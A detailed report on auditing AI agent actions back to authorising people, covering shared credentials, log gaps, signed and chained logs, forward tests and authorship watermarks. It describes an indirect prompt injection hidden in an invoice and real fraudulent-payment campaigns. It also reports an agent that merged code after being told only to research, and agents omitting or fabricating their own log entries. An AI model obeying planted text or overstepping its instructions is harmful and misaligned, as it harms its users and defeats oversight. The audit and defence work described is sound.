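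An auditor at Ana's company normally can't read this log. The gateway's record of the outgoing request and the reply has to serve instead. Each side can show something the other can't:

| Question | From Ana's company alone | From the payment company alone |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for the reversal? | Ana, if the internal records are complete | A holder of the `corp-recon` key |
| Did the request arrive? | Yes, if the gateway recorded a reply | Yes |
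| Did the payment company carry it out? | Only its reply, unless a bank statement confirms the refund | Yes, if it logged the result |
| Were there other calls with the same key? | Only those that went through the gateway | Yes, if it logged them all |

The last row is easy to overlook. If someone copied the API key and used it from another computer, the calls would appear in the payment company's log as `corp-recon` but not in the records of the company the key was issued to. An auditor who starts from the gateway's log can trace every call in it to a person and still miss these.

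If the connection fails after the gateway sends the request, the company can't tell whether the reversal went through. It also has no `rq-90c4` to look up, because the payment company creates that number and sends it with the reply. The gateway should create its own identifier before sending the request, so both sides can look up the attempt even if no reply arrives.

Kühlewind and Birkholz's audit design requires each side's delegation records to make sense without access to the other side's systems. They acknowledge that the design doesn't cover services that refuse to record what happened. If the payment company never created a record, an identifier sent by Ana's company can't replace it.

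Early deletion is easier to deal with. One option in the draft is for agents on both sides to exchange records over the connection they are already using. Ana's company would then have the payment company's record on 12 November, however long the payment company kept its own copy. But each party runs its own record store, so the auditor has to place more trust in that party than an independent record keeper would require.

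Most of this has to be in place before the call. At a minimum, the two companies need to agree on:

- **The request identifier.** The gateway creates a new one for each attempt, such as `act-73`. The payment company stores it beside its own number and returns both. A random code is better than Ana's name if the payment company has no need to know who she is.
- **The contents of the record.** It should include both identifiers, the application, the action, the payment, the result and the time in a stated time zone. If the payment company passes the request to a bank, the record should include the bank's reference too.
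- **Access.** The payment company's logs also contain other customers' data, so it will probably provide an extract. The contract should specify who can request one, how soon it must arrive, and who confirms that it is complete. A request for every call made with `corp-recon` in a given period can reveal calls that bypassed the gateway.
- **Retention.** If the payment company deletes its logs after 90 days, the record of Ana's reversal disappears on 10 February 2027. Both sides should keep their records for at least as long as either can dispute a payment, and stop deletion once a dispute begins. Kühlewind and Birkholz leave retention policies to later guidance.

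The company can check the arrangement by making a small reversal under a known employee's name, waiting a few weeks, and then asking the payment company for the record. A request on the same day wouldn't show whether the logs are kept that long.

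## When several people or agents share one identity

The payment company could keep perfect logs and still be unable to name anyone, because every reversal from Ana's company arrives under the same `corp-recon` key. Inside a company, too, a complete record may contain a name that fits more than one person or program. The outcome depends on what they share:

| What they share | Name in the record | Outcome |
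|---|---|---|
| One service account for many users | The service account | Broken, or ambiguous if other records from that moment fit several users |
| A person's password or token, which an agent also uses | The person | Looks resolved, but hides whether the person or the agent acted; misattributed if someone else gave the agent the job |
| A person's account on a computer, under which an agent runs | The person | The same |
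| An account name that passes to a new employee | The old holder's name, which is now the new holder's | Misattributed, if the auditor looks the name up in today's directory |

### Many users behind one service account

GitHub, a widely used site for storing and reviewing code, has a shared account called `web-flow`, similar to `recon_svc` at Ana's company. It appears as the committer when someone saves a change through the website. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) examined 5,291 changes to code that agents had written, and 4,693 (89%) had `web-flow` as the committer. None listed an agent there, so this field couldn't separate agents from people. GitHub also stores the author of each change, so a trace doesn't have to end at `web-flow`, but the database line for Ana's UPDATE has no second field like this.

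The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) describes an agent that works for a chat channel of twelve people with different permissions, and notes that current frameworks can't express whose permissions apply. This also complicates tracing. If Ana asks the channel's agent to void one payment and Ben adds a condition, they both started the chain, so even a perfect record leads to two people. The company could treat the team as the originating principal or have one member confirm each job, but it has to choose before the call.

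### An agent with a person's password or token

Systems hold people accountable by checking who is making a request and what they are allowed to do. In their post for NIST, Fisher and Galluzzo argue that sharing credentials undermines this check, whether the second user is a human or an agent. They are most concerned about financial transactions and health information, where non-repudiation is a core requirement.

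Members of the OpenID Foundation group report seeing agents log in as people in regulated industries. At private equity firms, AI assistants log in to email and document stores as one of the partners to examine companies the firm may buy. At insurers, agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The group gives no counts, so these reports show that the practice exists but not how common it is.

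If Ana had given the expense agent her own database password, the log would show only her name beside the agent's UPDATE. If Ben then used the agent while it still had her password, his changes would also appear under her name and be wrongly traced to her.

Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, measured the effect at Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers. Manji, the technical lead, ran many coding agents at once through a personal GitHub account. The company required someone other than the author to approve each change before it was merged into the main version of the code. During the two weeks in which it fully enforced this rule, the company merged 263 changes, not counting automatic updates, and every one had a valid approval. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was one an agent had submitted through Manji's account.

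GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals by the technical lead. In some cases the agent was passing on a decision Manji had made, and in others it relied on its own assessment. Manji kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now tell them apart.

An earlier incident at the company shows why the distinction matters. Someone started an agent to do research and told it to report without taking any action, but it merged two changes. The team learned of the merges from a routine query rather than from the agent's report. No agent at the company had its own GitHub account, so GitHub attributed the merges to a person who had not asked for them.

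### An agent under a local user account

People also run agents directly on their own computers. The operating system treats the agent as the person who started it, so the agent can use that person's files, saved logins and open browser sessions. The user doesn't have to hand over a password and may not realise that the agent has all this access. Fisher and Galluzzo note that many developers prefer this arrangement because it is convenient, but that it makes it hard to keep a central register of agents.

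Agents and people can continue to share an identity even when the team wants to label the agents' work. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which agents helped write a computer-checked proof. Of its 2,778 saved changes, 464 came from accounts named after agents and 324 more listed an agent as co-author. The other 1,990 (72%) carried a human account's name and no sign of an agent. Early in the project, agents on developers' computers used the GitHub logins saved there and added no label. The team set up separate accounts and labels only later.

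An auditor may not be able to recognise an agent's work reliably by its style. Horikawa, Li and colleagues tested this in *Agent or Human?* (2026), using 7.8 million changes from 1,226 code repositories. They removed the agents' labels and trained programs to tell agents' changes from humans'. Given one random change of each kind, the best program rated the agent's as more likely to be an agent's 86% of the time. But only 5.9% of the test changes came from agents. When the program had to classify each change, two-thirds of those it attributed to agents had originally had no agent label, and it missed half of the agents' changes.

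Some of those apparent errors may have been correct identifications, because Horikawa and colleagues counted every change without a known agent label as human. Even so, the programs relied mostly on long descriptions and large changes. When the researchers compared changes of similar size, one program did little better than chance at recognising work by Claude Code, a widely used coding agent. An auditor would have even less style to analyse in a short UPDATE.

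### An account that passes to someone new

A log entry that was correct on the day of the call can mislead an auditor later if the username is reassigned. AWS's *Use user IDs in IAM policies for access control and automation* gives the example of John Doe, who leaves a company, and Jane Doe, who later joins and receives the same username, `j.doe`. AWS is concerned that Jane inherits John's permissions, but the reused username also makes John's old calls look like Jane's to an auditor.

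This could happen with Ana's tokens, because they identify her by email address. If she leaves in 2027 and a new Ana receives `ana@corp.example`, an auditor who looks up the address in 2028 will find the wrong person, even though the signature on the old token will still be valid.

According to Microsoft, the common login standard OpenID Connect requires applications to identify an account by the issuer and the `sub` value together, and forbids the issuer from ever giving the same `sub` to someone else. An email address is suitable only if the company never reassigns it. A random, permanent ID is safer if the company keeps the record of who held it after that person leaves.

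### How common sharing is

The most direct figures come from a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports how agents are represented when they act. Respondents could choose several answers:

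- 52% said an application or workload identity.
- 43% said a shared or generic service account.
- 36% said a dedicated identity for the agent.
- 31% said a human user's identity.
- 12% were unsure.

The survey supports the claim that sharing is widespread, but it doesn't establish a precise rate. Even with a random sample, the 43% could be off by about six points either way. The survey also counts organisations, so a company with one shared account counts the same as a company with hundreds.

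Of the organisations surveyed, 32% said they could distinguish "very clearly" between human and agent activity. Baron's summary states that the other 68% "cannot clearly distinguish" between them, but that group includes any organisation that could do so fairly well. In addition, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions to the "underlying context or initiator", though only 25% agreed strongly. The two results are compatible, since a company may be able to trace most calls with some effort. But finding the context is easier than finding a person, so the 69% is not an estimate of how many would pass the tracing test.

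*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) checked 7,973 online servers that provide tools to agents. About 41% required no login, so their logs can't record a verified caller identity. Another 29% used fixed tokens or API keys, and 30% used OAuth. These figures don't measure sharing directly, because a fixed key may belong to just one person, but they show that about 70% of the servers lack a standard way to link a call to a user's account.

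### Matching by time

When many people share an account, an auditor may try to identify who authorised a call by looking for a request made shortly before it. This works only if the agent isn't busy.

Suppose the expense agent receives 240 requests an hour, at random and independently of each other. Let *λ* be the average rate and *w* the length of the time window that the auditor searches. The average number of other requests in the window is *λw*, and the chance that there are none is:

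```
P(no other request) = e^(−λw)
```

We can see why by dividing the window into *n* equal slices. Each has a chance of about *λw*/*n* of containing a request, so the chance that all are empty is about (1 − *λw*/*n*)ⁿ. This approaches e^(−*λw*) as the slices get smaller.

At 240 requests an hour, one arrives every 15 seconds on average:

| Window before the call | Other requests, on average | Chance of none |
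|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.33 | 72% |
| 15 seconds | 1 | 37% |
| 30 seconds | 2 | 13.5% |
| 60 seconds | 4 | 1.8% |

Ana's request arrived at 14:02:55 and the UPDATE ran 14 seconds later, so the 5-second window would miss her request, even though that window looks best. In 72% of such cases, the auditor would find no request in the window. In another 24%, the auditor would find one request, from someone else, and might name the wrong person.

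Choosing the window more carefully helps only a little. Suppose the delay between request and call also varies at random, with an average of 15 seconds and an exponential distribution, so that short delays are the most common. The chance that the right request falls inside the window is then 1 − e^(−*w*/15), and the chance that no other request does is e^(−*w*/15). The chance that both happen is the product of the two. Because they add up to 1, the product is largest when each is one half, which requires a window of about 10 seconds. Even then, the auditor finds the right request and no others in only 25% of cases. In another 17%, the window contains only one request and it is the wrong one. When the auditor finds a single request, it is therefore wrong about 41% of the time.

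These figures depend on the request rate. At four requests an hour, a 30-second window would contain no other requests 97% of the time, so time matching could work well if calls follow requests quickly. But requests tend to come in bursts. If the rate rises to 600 an hour at the end of the month, the same window would contain no other requests less than 1% of the time, so the auditor should use the rate around the time of the call, not the daily average.

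### Evidence that narrows the candidates

Other details can rule out some of the competing requests. If the auditor can read the requests and only one in twenty asks the agent to void a payment, the competing rate falls from 240 to 12 an hour. A 30-second window then contains no other candidates 90% of the time. Searching for requests that mention payment 88213 would usually leave only one request.

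| Evidence | What it can separate | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Ana's laptop from the agent's server, but not two users of that server or Ana from an agent on her laptop | Fairly far, if the receiving system took it from the connection itself; a proxy or VPN can hide the original address |
| Token ID | A call with a particular token from a browser session | Far, for which token someone used; it doesn't show who used it |
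| Program name | One type of software from another | Not far, because the caller usually supplies the name |
| Query content | Requests about different payments | Far for a rare value such as a payment number, unless two people asked about the same payment or the agent chose it |
| Task records | One job from another, even in the same second | Far, if something other than the agent wrote them |
| Leave and login records | People who could have made a request from those who could not | Useful for ruling people out, but a scheduled job can run while its owner is away |

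Some logs already include several of these. GitHub's *Audit log events for your enterprise* lists fields for a token ID, a hash of the token, the name of the calling program and whether the actor is an agent.

Manji's study suggests that content and task records can make up for a wide time window. Manji searched saved transcripts of the agents' sessions for commands that approved or merged a change, and matched them to GitHub's records within ten minutes for direct commands and four hours for scripts that wait for tests. Such wide windows could work because the commands usually identified the change they applied to. In a hand check of 30 matches, 29 were correct. The other linked a merge to a command that had been stopped before a later command performed the merge.

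The test was small, with thirty matches from one company, and it measured only whether Manji had found the right command, not whether a person had made the decision. It also depended on transcripts that Claude Code deletes after about 30 days.

### Repairs, from cheapest to most expensive

A company can start by recording permanent user IDs and not reusing names. This takes little work because many systems already create such IDs. AWS's *CloudTrail use cases for IAM Identity Center* describes a unique user ID that never changes. Some companies block reuse of a name only for a fixed period. An example in Truyo's *IA.L2-3.5.5* uses 24 months, which would be too short for a company that keeps its database logs for seven years. Permanent IDs solve the problem of reassigned accounts but not the other three cases.

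Labelling agents' work also takes little effort, but an agent's own label is easy to omit or lose. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that agents can save changes on a developer's behalf with or without disclosing it. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) notes that labels may disappear when a developer combines several changes into one. At Bashi AI, Manji checked 342 unlabelled proposed changes from the lead's account, and agents had opened at least 330 of them. A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a person did the work.

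Labels are more reliable if the receiving system adds them. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes records that mark the actor as an agent, give the session ID and name the person who started the work. But the page covers GitHub's own Copilot agent, and an outside agent that uses Ana's token would probably still appear in the log as Ana.

Giving each agent its own account takes more work. In Baron's survey, 40% of respondents said setting up and maintaining login for a typical agent takes three days of work or less, 27% said it takes longer and 32% didn't know. The OpenID Foundation calls separate identities for agents its most important recommendation. Separate accounts let a company shut down an agent without locking out its user. But if forty people use the same agent, its account doesn't show which of them made a request. An agent on Ana's laptop may also find her saved login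 and use that instead of its own.

To identify the person as well, the company has to send a verified name with each call, for example through token exchange or AWS source identity. This may require changes to every agent and service along the chain. Sending the name resolves most shared-account traces, but it won't detect a leftover token from Ben's job or establish who is responsible for a request from a group.

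The repair that takes the most work is to separate agents from people's credentials altogether. Fisher and Galluzzo suggest running local agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes credentials tied to a device's hardware, which an attacker can't simply copy to another computer. With both in place, a call under Ana's login is much better evidence that Ana made it herself. A call under the agent's credential shows which agent made it, but the auditor still needs a record of the request to know whether the agent was acting for Ana or Ben.

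## When records are missing, altered or written by the agent itself

Separate credentials for Ana and the agent don't help an auditor if the record of her request is gone. Records go missing for several reasons, and each leaves a different pattern:

| Cause | What the auditor finds | What confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Logging is off for some types of event | One type of call is missing for every user, while other types are present | The logging settings on the day of the call |
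| The company keeps only a sample of traces | Whole runs are missing at random, in about the same proportion for every user | The sampling rate |
| Calls bypass the gateway | The receiving system logged a call that the gateway didn't | A comparison of the two logs, call by call |
| Retention has expired | One system has nothing before a certain date, while others go back further | The retention setting |
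| Someone redacted the record for privacy | The record exists, but the name or request is blank or replaced by a code | The redaction rules and any table that links codes to names |
| Deliveries to the log store failed | Many users' records are missing for a short period, often around a restart | The sender's error log and its count of records sent |
| Clocks disagree | Both systems have a record, but the times don't match or an effect seems to precede its cause | A search by identifier instead of time |

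Clock differences are on the list although nothing is missing, because an auditor matching by time could reject the right record.

Mishra and Sharad distinguish mandatory routing, where network rules block every path to a tool except the gateway, from best-effort routing, where the agent is supposed to use the gateway but can bypass it. Only mandatory routing lets an auditor treat a missing gateway record as evidence that no call took place. They also suggest comparing the log with a list of the tools the company expects an agent to use, because a tool with no events stands out. This would expose an agent that had stopped using the gateway for a tool altogether, but not one that bypassed it for one call among hundreds.

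### Two gaps at Microsoft

In September 2024, Microsoft lost some of its customers' security logs. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*, a bug in an internal monitoring agent (a background program, not an AI agent) stopped some logs from reaching Microsoft's storage from about 23:00 UTC on 2 September. Engineers had triggered the bug by rolling out a fix for a different one. They noticed the problem on 5 September and two weeks later began restarting the program periodically, which helped only partly. The security company Mitiga says the affected period ended on 3 October. Microsoft told customers that a security compromise had not caused the loss, and it told Cybersecurity Dive that it had rolled back a service change.

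Nobody can recover the lost data. The gaps affected at least eight services, including Entra's sign-in logs, so a trace of a call from that month could fail at the last step, the person's login, even if the record of the call survived. A customer who checked the logging settings would have found nothing wrong.

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, logs administrative changes by default, according to Microsoft's documentation. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that four types of change left no record: changing an agent's login requirement, changing its conversation logging, sharing it with more users and publishing a new version. Someone with editing rights could therefore have opened an agent to anonymous users and turned off its conversation log without leaving a record of either change. The agent's later calls could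 not then have been traced to a named person.

Datadog Security Labs found the gap on 29 August 2025 and reported it on 2 September. Microsoft reproduced it, rated it "Important" and had fixed all four types by 5 October. In November, two of them were missing again. One returned intermittently in January 2026, and on 2 March Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the remaining problem. Datadog sells log monitoring, so it benefits from such findings, but Microsoft's confirmation supports the original report. The evidence for the later relapse comes only from Datadog's tests.

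### Why working backwards can't find an unlogged call

Suppose an auditor picks 100 lines from the payments log and traces every one to a person. The score would be perfect even if the database had failed to log another 50 changes, because the auditor could not have picked those.

Financial auditors have the same problem. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US audit regulator PCAOB, warns that checking recorded customer debts won't reliably reveal unrecorded ones. To find omissions, the auditor has to start from a source that includes them, such as shipping documents instead of recorded sales. For Ana's company, that source could be the bank statement or a list of employees' requests.

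Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a short proof of the general point:

1. Suppose an agent makes two authorised calls, *a* and *b*, and logs both.
2. In another possible history, the agent also makes an unauthorised call, *c*, and leaves it out of the log.
3. The log is identical in both histories, so any method that reads only the log must give the same answer for both.
4. The claim "every call was authorised" is true in the first history and false in the second. A method that never confirms a false claim therefore can't confirm this one.

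If a gateway outside the agent's control also records calls, *c* appears in its log and the two histories no longer look the same.

### The forward test

An auditor can look for unlogged calls by submitting known requests, listing the calls they should cause and searching the logs for each one. Datadog Security Labs found the Copilot Studio gap this way. Its researchers created an agent, changed its settings, published it and shared it, then checked the log after 30 minutes and again after 24 hours. Only two types of event had appeared. The researchers identified the four missing types by comparing their actions with Microsoft's list of logged activities.

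The list of expected calls is harder to write when an agent chooses its own steps, so the auditor should use tasks that leave it little choice. Suppose Ana's company creates 40 invoices from a test supplier and pays each one twice, for a small amount. Four employees then ask the expense agent to correct ten each. Every correction should cause five calls, or 200 in total:

| Call | Expected | Found | Missing |
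|---|---|---|---|
| Take on the `recon-agent` role | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Read the invoice | 40 | 31 | 9 |
| Void the second payment | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Ask the payment company for a reversal | 40 | 37 | 3 |
| Email the supplier | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| **Total** | **200** | **188** | **12** |

The auditor finds 188 of the 200 calls, so 12 (6%) are missing. If all 188 lead to the right employee, a backward test on the same logs would show a 100% success rate.

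The agent may have skipped a step, so the auditor has to establish that a call took place before counting its record as missing. The payment provider can confirm the reversals. Reading a file changes nothing that the auditor could check later, so the company could put a random code in each test invoice and have the agent repeat it in its reply to show that it read the file.

The nine missing reads are all of older invoices in an archive bucket where nobody had switched on logging. These were the only archived invoices in the test, and the log missed all of them. The three missing reversal requests fall within one minute, when the gateway restarted. The 6% rate doesn't apply to any one type of call. If the test had included no archived invoices, only 3 of the 200 calls would have been missing, or 1.5%, and the auditor would not have found the unlogged bucket, which is the worse problem.

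A test during a quiet hour would probably have missed the restart too. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a log must stay complete under real load as well as resist tampering. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for signed agent permissions, includes a plan to restart its proxy and interrupt another service, then measure what share of the calls seen upstream have a log record. The target is 100%, and any gap would count as a defect.

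The company should repeat the forward test after software updates. Two of the four Copilot Studio events worked in October 2025 but failed in November, so a test run only in October would have missed the failures.

### Counts and sequence numbers

A forward test covers only the calls it causes. For everyday traffic, the company can compare totals. If the gateway sent 4,310 changes to the payments database on 12 November and the database logged 4,298, at least 12 records are missing. Equal totals don't prove that the log is complete, because one lost record and one call that bypassed the gateway would cancel out. Matching the event identifiers in both directions finds both errors.

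Sequence numbers can show which record is missing. If the gateway numbers its calls and the log contains 5101, 5102 and 5104, the auditor knows to look for 5103. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating systems with many agents, gives each channel its own sequence, so an omission leaves a gap. This works only for channels that pass through its recorders.

The gateway has to number each record before sending it. If the log store numbers records as they arrive, a lost delivery leaves no gap in the sequence. A missing final record leaves no gap either, even when the gateway assigns the numbers, so each day the gateway should also report the last number it used.

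### "None" and "unknown"

A record may exist but have no entry for the grant of authority behind the call. An empty field could mean that the program was working under its own permissions, or that the gateway failed to find out whose job it was. The gateway should record these differently:

```
02:00:00  SELECT payments   account=backup_svc   grant=none
14:03:09  UPDATE payments   account=recon_svc    grant=g-204
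14:03:21  UPDATE payments   account=recon_svc    grant=unknown
```

The auditor can look up who scheduled the backup at two in the morning. The last line requires a search for a missing grant, and the trace is broken until the auditor finds one. If both fields were blank, the auditor might mistake the last call for routine maintenance and not count it as a failure.

Mishra and Sharad's proposed "unbound" label covers both programs that needed no grant and programs whose grant the gateway couldn't identify. A company would do better to use a separate label for each case. The gateway should write `none`, meaning that no grant was needed, only when it has positive evidence, such as a list of programs allowed to work on their own.

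A grant missing from a log is also ambiguous if the log has gaps. In one of Zhao's constructed cases, an agent sends an email that needed a person's approval, and the approval server's log for that hour is lost. Zhao treats whether the email was approved as undecidable, because approval may have been given, and treats the lost log as a separate failure. If the log were complete and showed no approval, that would prove a violation.

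### What append-only, chained and signed logs detect

So far the records have been missing by accident or design, but someone may also change them afterwards. Nian and colleagues grade protection against this on a scale of four levels:

| Level | How it works | What it stops or reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Anyone with write access can edit the log | Nothing | Any change |
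| Append-only | The storage refuses to delete or reorder entries | Deletion by ordinary users and programs | Changes by an administrator who can override the storage |
| Hash-chained | Each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before | Edits and deletions in the middle of the log | Removal of the latest entries, or a complete rewrite |
| Signed | The log's keeper signs entries or batches with a private key | Edits by anyone without the key, which outsiders can check | False entries, and calls that nobody entered |

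The fingerprints in a chain come from a hash function, *H*, which gives a completely different result if its input changes even slightly:

```
h1 = H(entry 1)
h2 = H(h1, entry 2)
h3 = H(h2, entry 3)
```

If someone replaces Ana's name with Ben's in entry 2, h2 and h3 no longer match. To hide the change, that person has to recalculate h2 and every fingerprint after it. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a safety layer for AI agents in genetic design, acknowledges that anyone with administrative control of the layer's log could do this.

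Removing the latest entries is even easier, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), an architecture for agents that work across organisations, reports a short test of its signed and chained log. The check caught forged signatures and altered identities, times, tools and arguments, but it missed deletions from the end because nothing recorded how long the log should be. *BioFirewall*'s remedy is to give another party the latest fingerprint and the number of entries. If Ana's company did this every hour, a later rewrite of the older entries would not match the fingerprints the other party held.

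Signed entries also need a chain or sequence numbers to reveal deletions. If the record keeper signs each entry separately, someone can remove one without invalidating the signatures on the rest.

### A valid signature on a false or incomplete log

A valid signature shows that whoever held the key signed the entry. If the sub-agent presents a leftover token from Ben's job, even a gateway that is working correctly will record Ben's name beside Ana's correction and sign the entry, so the mistake will pass a signature check.

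A signed log can also leave calls out. In Zhao's proof, the log is the same whether or not the agent made call *c*, so its signatures and fingerprints are the same too. In Zhao's example, an agent's log passes every check and lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have bypassed its log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account.

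*Hearsay* (2026) compares an agent's record with one kept outside the agent. The software that runs an agent, called its harness, has to send requests to a language model and receive replies. A separate process writes these to a ledger that the harness can't control, and a public service timestamps the latest entry. Comparing the two records reveals items in the ledger that the harness left out of its own record, as well as items the harness invented or rewrote, which are missing from the ledger.

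Zhao reports an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of them, because the harness calculated the chain over entries that were already wrong. The outside log flagged all 28, but *Hearsay* notes that an entry can show what an agent said, not that it was true. If the sub-agent wrote "Ana approved this", the ledger would be reliable evidence only that it wrote those words.

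### Who should keep the log

An agent's own log is useful to engineers, but Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that it can't give outsiders proof that holds up against a later denial, because the same party makes the claim and supplies the evidence. They want the receiving service to record each request as it arrived, not as the agent described it, and a separate auditing service to sign the records.

For stronger evidence, the auditing service can register records in a transparency log, an append-only register that issues a receipt for each entry. The company then can't deny that a record existed or show different versions to different auditors. But receipts cover only records that someone submitted, and Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design fails if the operators of all the roles collude.

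At Ana's company, the team that runs the expense agent could keep the agent's log, the security team could keep the gateway's and the database administrators could keep the payments log. No team should be able to edit another team's log. This separation gives little protection if one administrator has full access to all three systems, so the auditor should check actual permissions rather than the organisation chart.

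An outside party can help without seeing personal data, because an hourly fingerprint and entry count contain no names. The computing time is also small. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure*, all the identity, permission and logging checks for a request with one tool call took about 174 microseconds on a laptop, in a single benchmark that did not test heavy load. Finding a second record for every kind of call is harder. Zhao recommends naming an independent writer for each type of consequential action and routinely comparing its records with the agent's.

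### How long to keep records, and how much

A trace is possible only until the first record it depends on is deleted. After criticism over a breach in 2023, Microsoft raised its default retention for audit logs from 90 to 180 days, according to Help Net Security. At 180 days, a login record from 12 November 2026 would expire on 11 May 2027.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, but it doesn't specify which records would prove a particular claim. An expense agent may not count as high-risk. Zhao notes that the requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

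Keeping every record isn't a good solution either, because Ana's messages to the agent may contain bank details or a colleague's medical expenses. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full audit records can conflict with data-minimisation rules such as those in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. They don't establish which privacy methods leave enough evidence for an audit.

The company could keep some parts of a record longer than others. For example, it could keep Ana's user ID, the event identifiers and the payment number for seven years, and delete the full message after a few months. It needs to keep the payment number because that can reveal a token left over from Ben's job. If the company replaces names with codes, it has to keep the table linking the codes to the names for as long as it keeps the log.

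Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering only a hash of a conversation and storing the text elsewhere under tighter control. An auditor can then check that a surviving copy is genuine, but can't recover a deleted one. A plain hash also gives little privacy for short messages. Anyone could hash "void payment 88213" and the same message with other payment numbers until one matches. Adding a secret random value to the message before hashing prevents this.

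### A recorder that checks each call

Nian and colleagues tested whether recording calls as they happen would slow agents down. Their program, Aegis, intercepts tool calls before they run, scans the arguments for signs of risk, then allows each call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by 23.1 milliseconds or less. Users would hardly notice this, because a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond.

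Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The researchers who tested the tool also built it, and the test doesn't show how well it would block attacks designed to evade it.

For tracing, the content of the records matters more than the delay. Each record includes the tool, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision. Aegis signs and chains the records, which puts them at the top level of the integrity scale. But they identify only the program that made the call and its session, with little of the chain above it. In Ana's case, such a record would show the sub-agent and the exact UPDATE, but the trace could still break before it reached her. Nian and colleagues list recording the whole chain as an open problem, so the 8.3-millisecond delay covers only the record of the call itself.

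### Recovering authorship when the logs are gone

An agent's text can sometimes show which agent wrote it, if the company prepared for this in advance. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, describe a method for a report or email that several agents wrote together:

1. A language model writes by choosing tokens, which are words or parts of words, according to their probabilities. Each agent has a secret key that makes some tokens slightly more likely and others less likely.
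2. The auditor has a register of the keys. For the token at position *j* and each agent *a*, the key gives a score, *x*ⱼ(*a*), which tends to be higher if that agent wrote the token.
3. One token proves very little, so the auditor averages the scores over a window of *w* tokens starting at position *t*:

```
f(t, a) = [x_t(a) + x_(t+1)(a) + ... + x_(t+w-1)(a)] / w
```

4. A shift in the lead of the highest-scoring agent marks a likely boundary between authors. The auditor assigns each segment to the agent whose key fits it best.

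*Auditable Agents* reports that the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent in tests with four to six agents. In a harder test, which used transcripts of failed runs with all the agents' names removed, the method led to the agent responsible in only 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, though the alternatives did so in at most 4.2%. The method also assumes that every agent applied its key honestly while writing.

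Even a perfect result would not identify Ana. The register links keys to agents, and she and Ben use the same expense agent, so text written for either of them would carry the same signal. The company could give every job its own key, but it would then need a surviving record that connects the key to Ana's request. The method recovers the order of the segments in the final text, but not who delegated work to whom. A downstream call may also not leave enough text to examine. The UPDATE that voided payment 88213 is a single line of SQL, which is far too short for a pattern that emerges only over many tokens.

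## What a resolved name does not establish

Even if all the records survive unaltered and the trace of the UPDATE correctly leads to Ana, her manager needs evidence from outside the tracing test to conclude that she wanted the payment voided, that the agent voided it because she said so, or that she should answer for any mistake.

| Claim | What it means for the UPDATE | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
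| Authority | The agent was using permissions that came from Ana | The resolved trace |
| Intent | Ana asked the agent to void this payment | The text of her request, or an approval she understood |
| Cause | Ana's request led the agent to void this payment | A record of what the agent read and where it got the payment number |
| Responsibility | Ana should answer for the result | All of the above, plus the duties and the actual control of everyone involved |

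Mishra and Sharad acknowledge the same limit in their own system. Their delegation identifier ties an action to the grant it ran under, but does not show whether the person intended the action, the agent made an error or an attacker manipulated the agent.

A resolved name shows that the agent used Ana's permissions, but not that she asked for the specific action. The scope `payments.void` covers every payment in the table, so the agent could void the wrong one and still be using her permissions. In the worked database trace, the auditor also had her message about payment 88213, which is good evidence of intent. But the trace would still have resolved to Ana if she had written only "sort out this supplier".

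### Instructions hidden in a document

Suppose Ana gives the agent only the invoice number and asks it to void the duplicate payment. The supplier wants to keep both payments, so it has added a line of white text to the invoice, addressed to AI agents, that falsely identifies payment 88197 as the duplicate. The sub-agent reads the file and voids 88197, which the company owed to someone else.

This kind of attack is called indirect prompt injection, and criminals already use it. The OECD incident entry *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) describes two campaigns, documented by the security company Zscaler, in which hidden text on websites led agents to make payments their users had not authorised.

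The UPDATE ran under Ana's authority, but she didn't ask for it. The agent opened the invoice only because of her request, but the hidden line made it pick that payment instead of a different one. Ordinary logs rarely distinguish these two causes. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that a flat log may show that an agent fetched a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning.

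Evidence that a document influenced the call doesn't show what Ana authorised either. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice without giving her account number. The agent has to look the number up, so the banking tool's answer must influence the transfer, but the user still chose Alice. If text in the answer redirects the money to Mallory, the influence comes through the same channel, but the user has not authorised the transfer.

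A common type of guardrail score estimates how much an action depends on outside text compared with the user's request. In a test of 24 matched cases, the action and the authorisation stayed the same, and only one value, such as an account number, moved from the request to a tool's output. The score shifted towards "attack" in all 24 cases. On average, it shifted further than when the action was replaced with one the user had not authorised.

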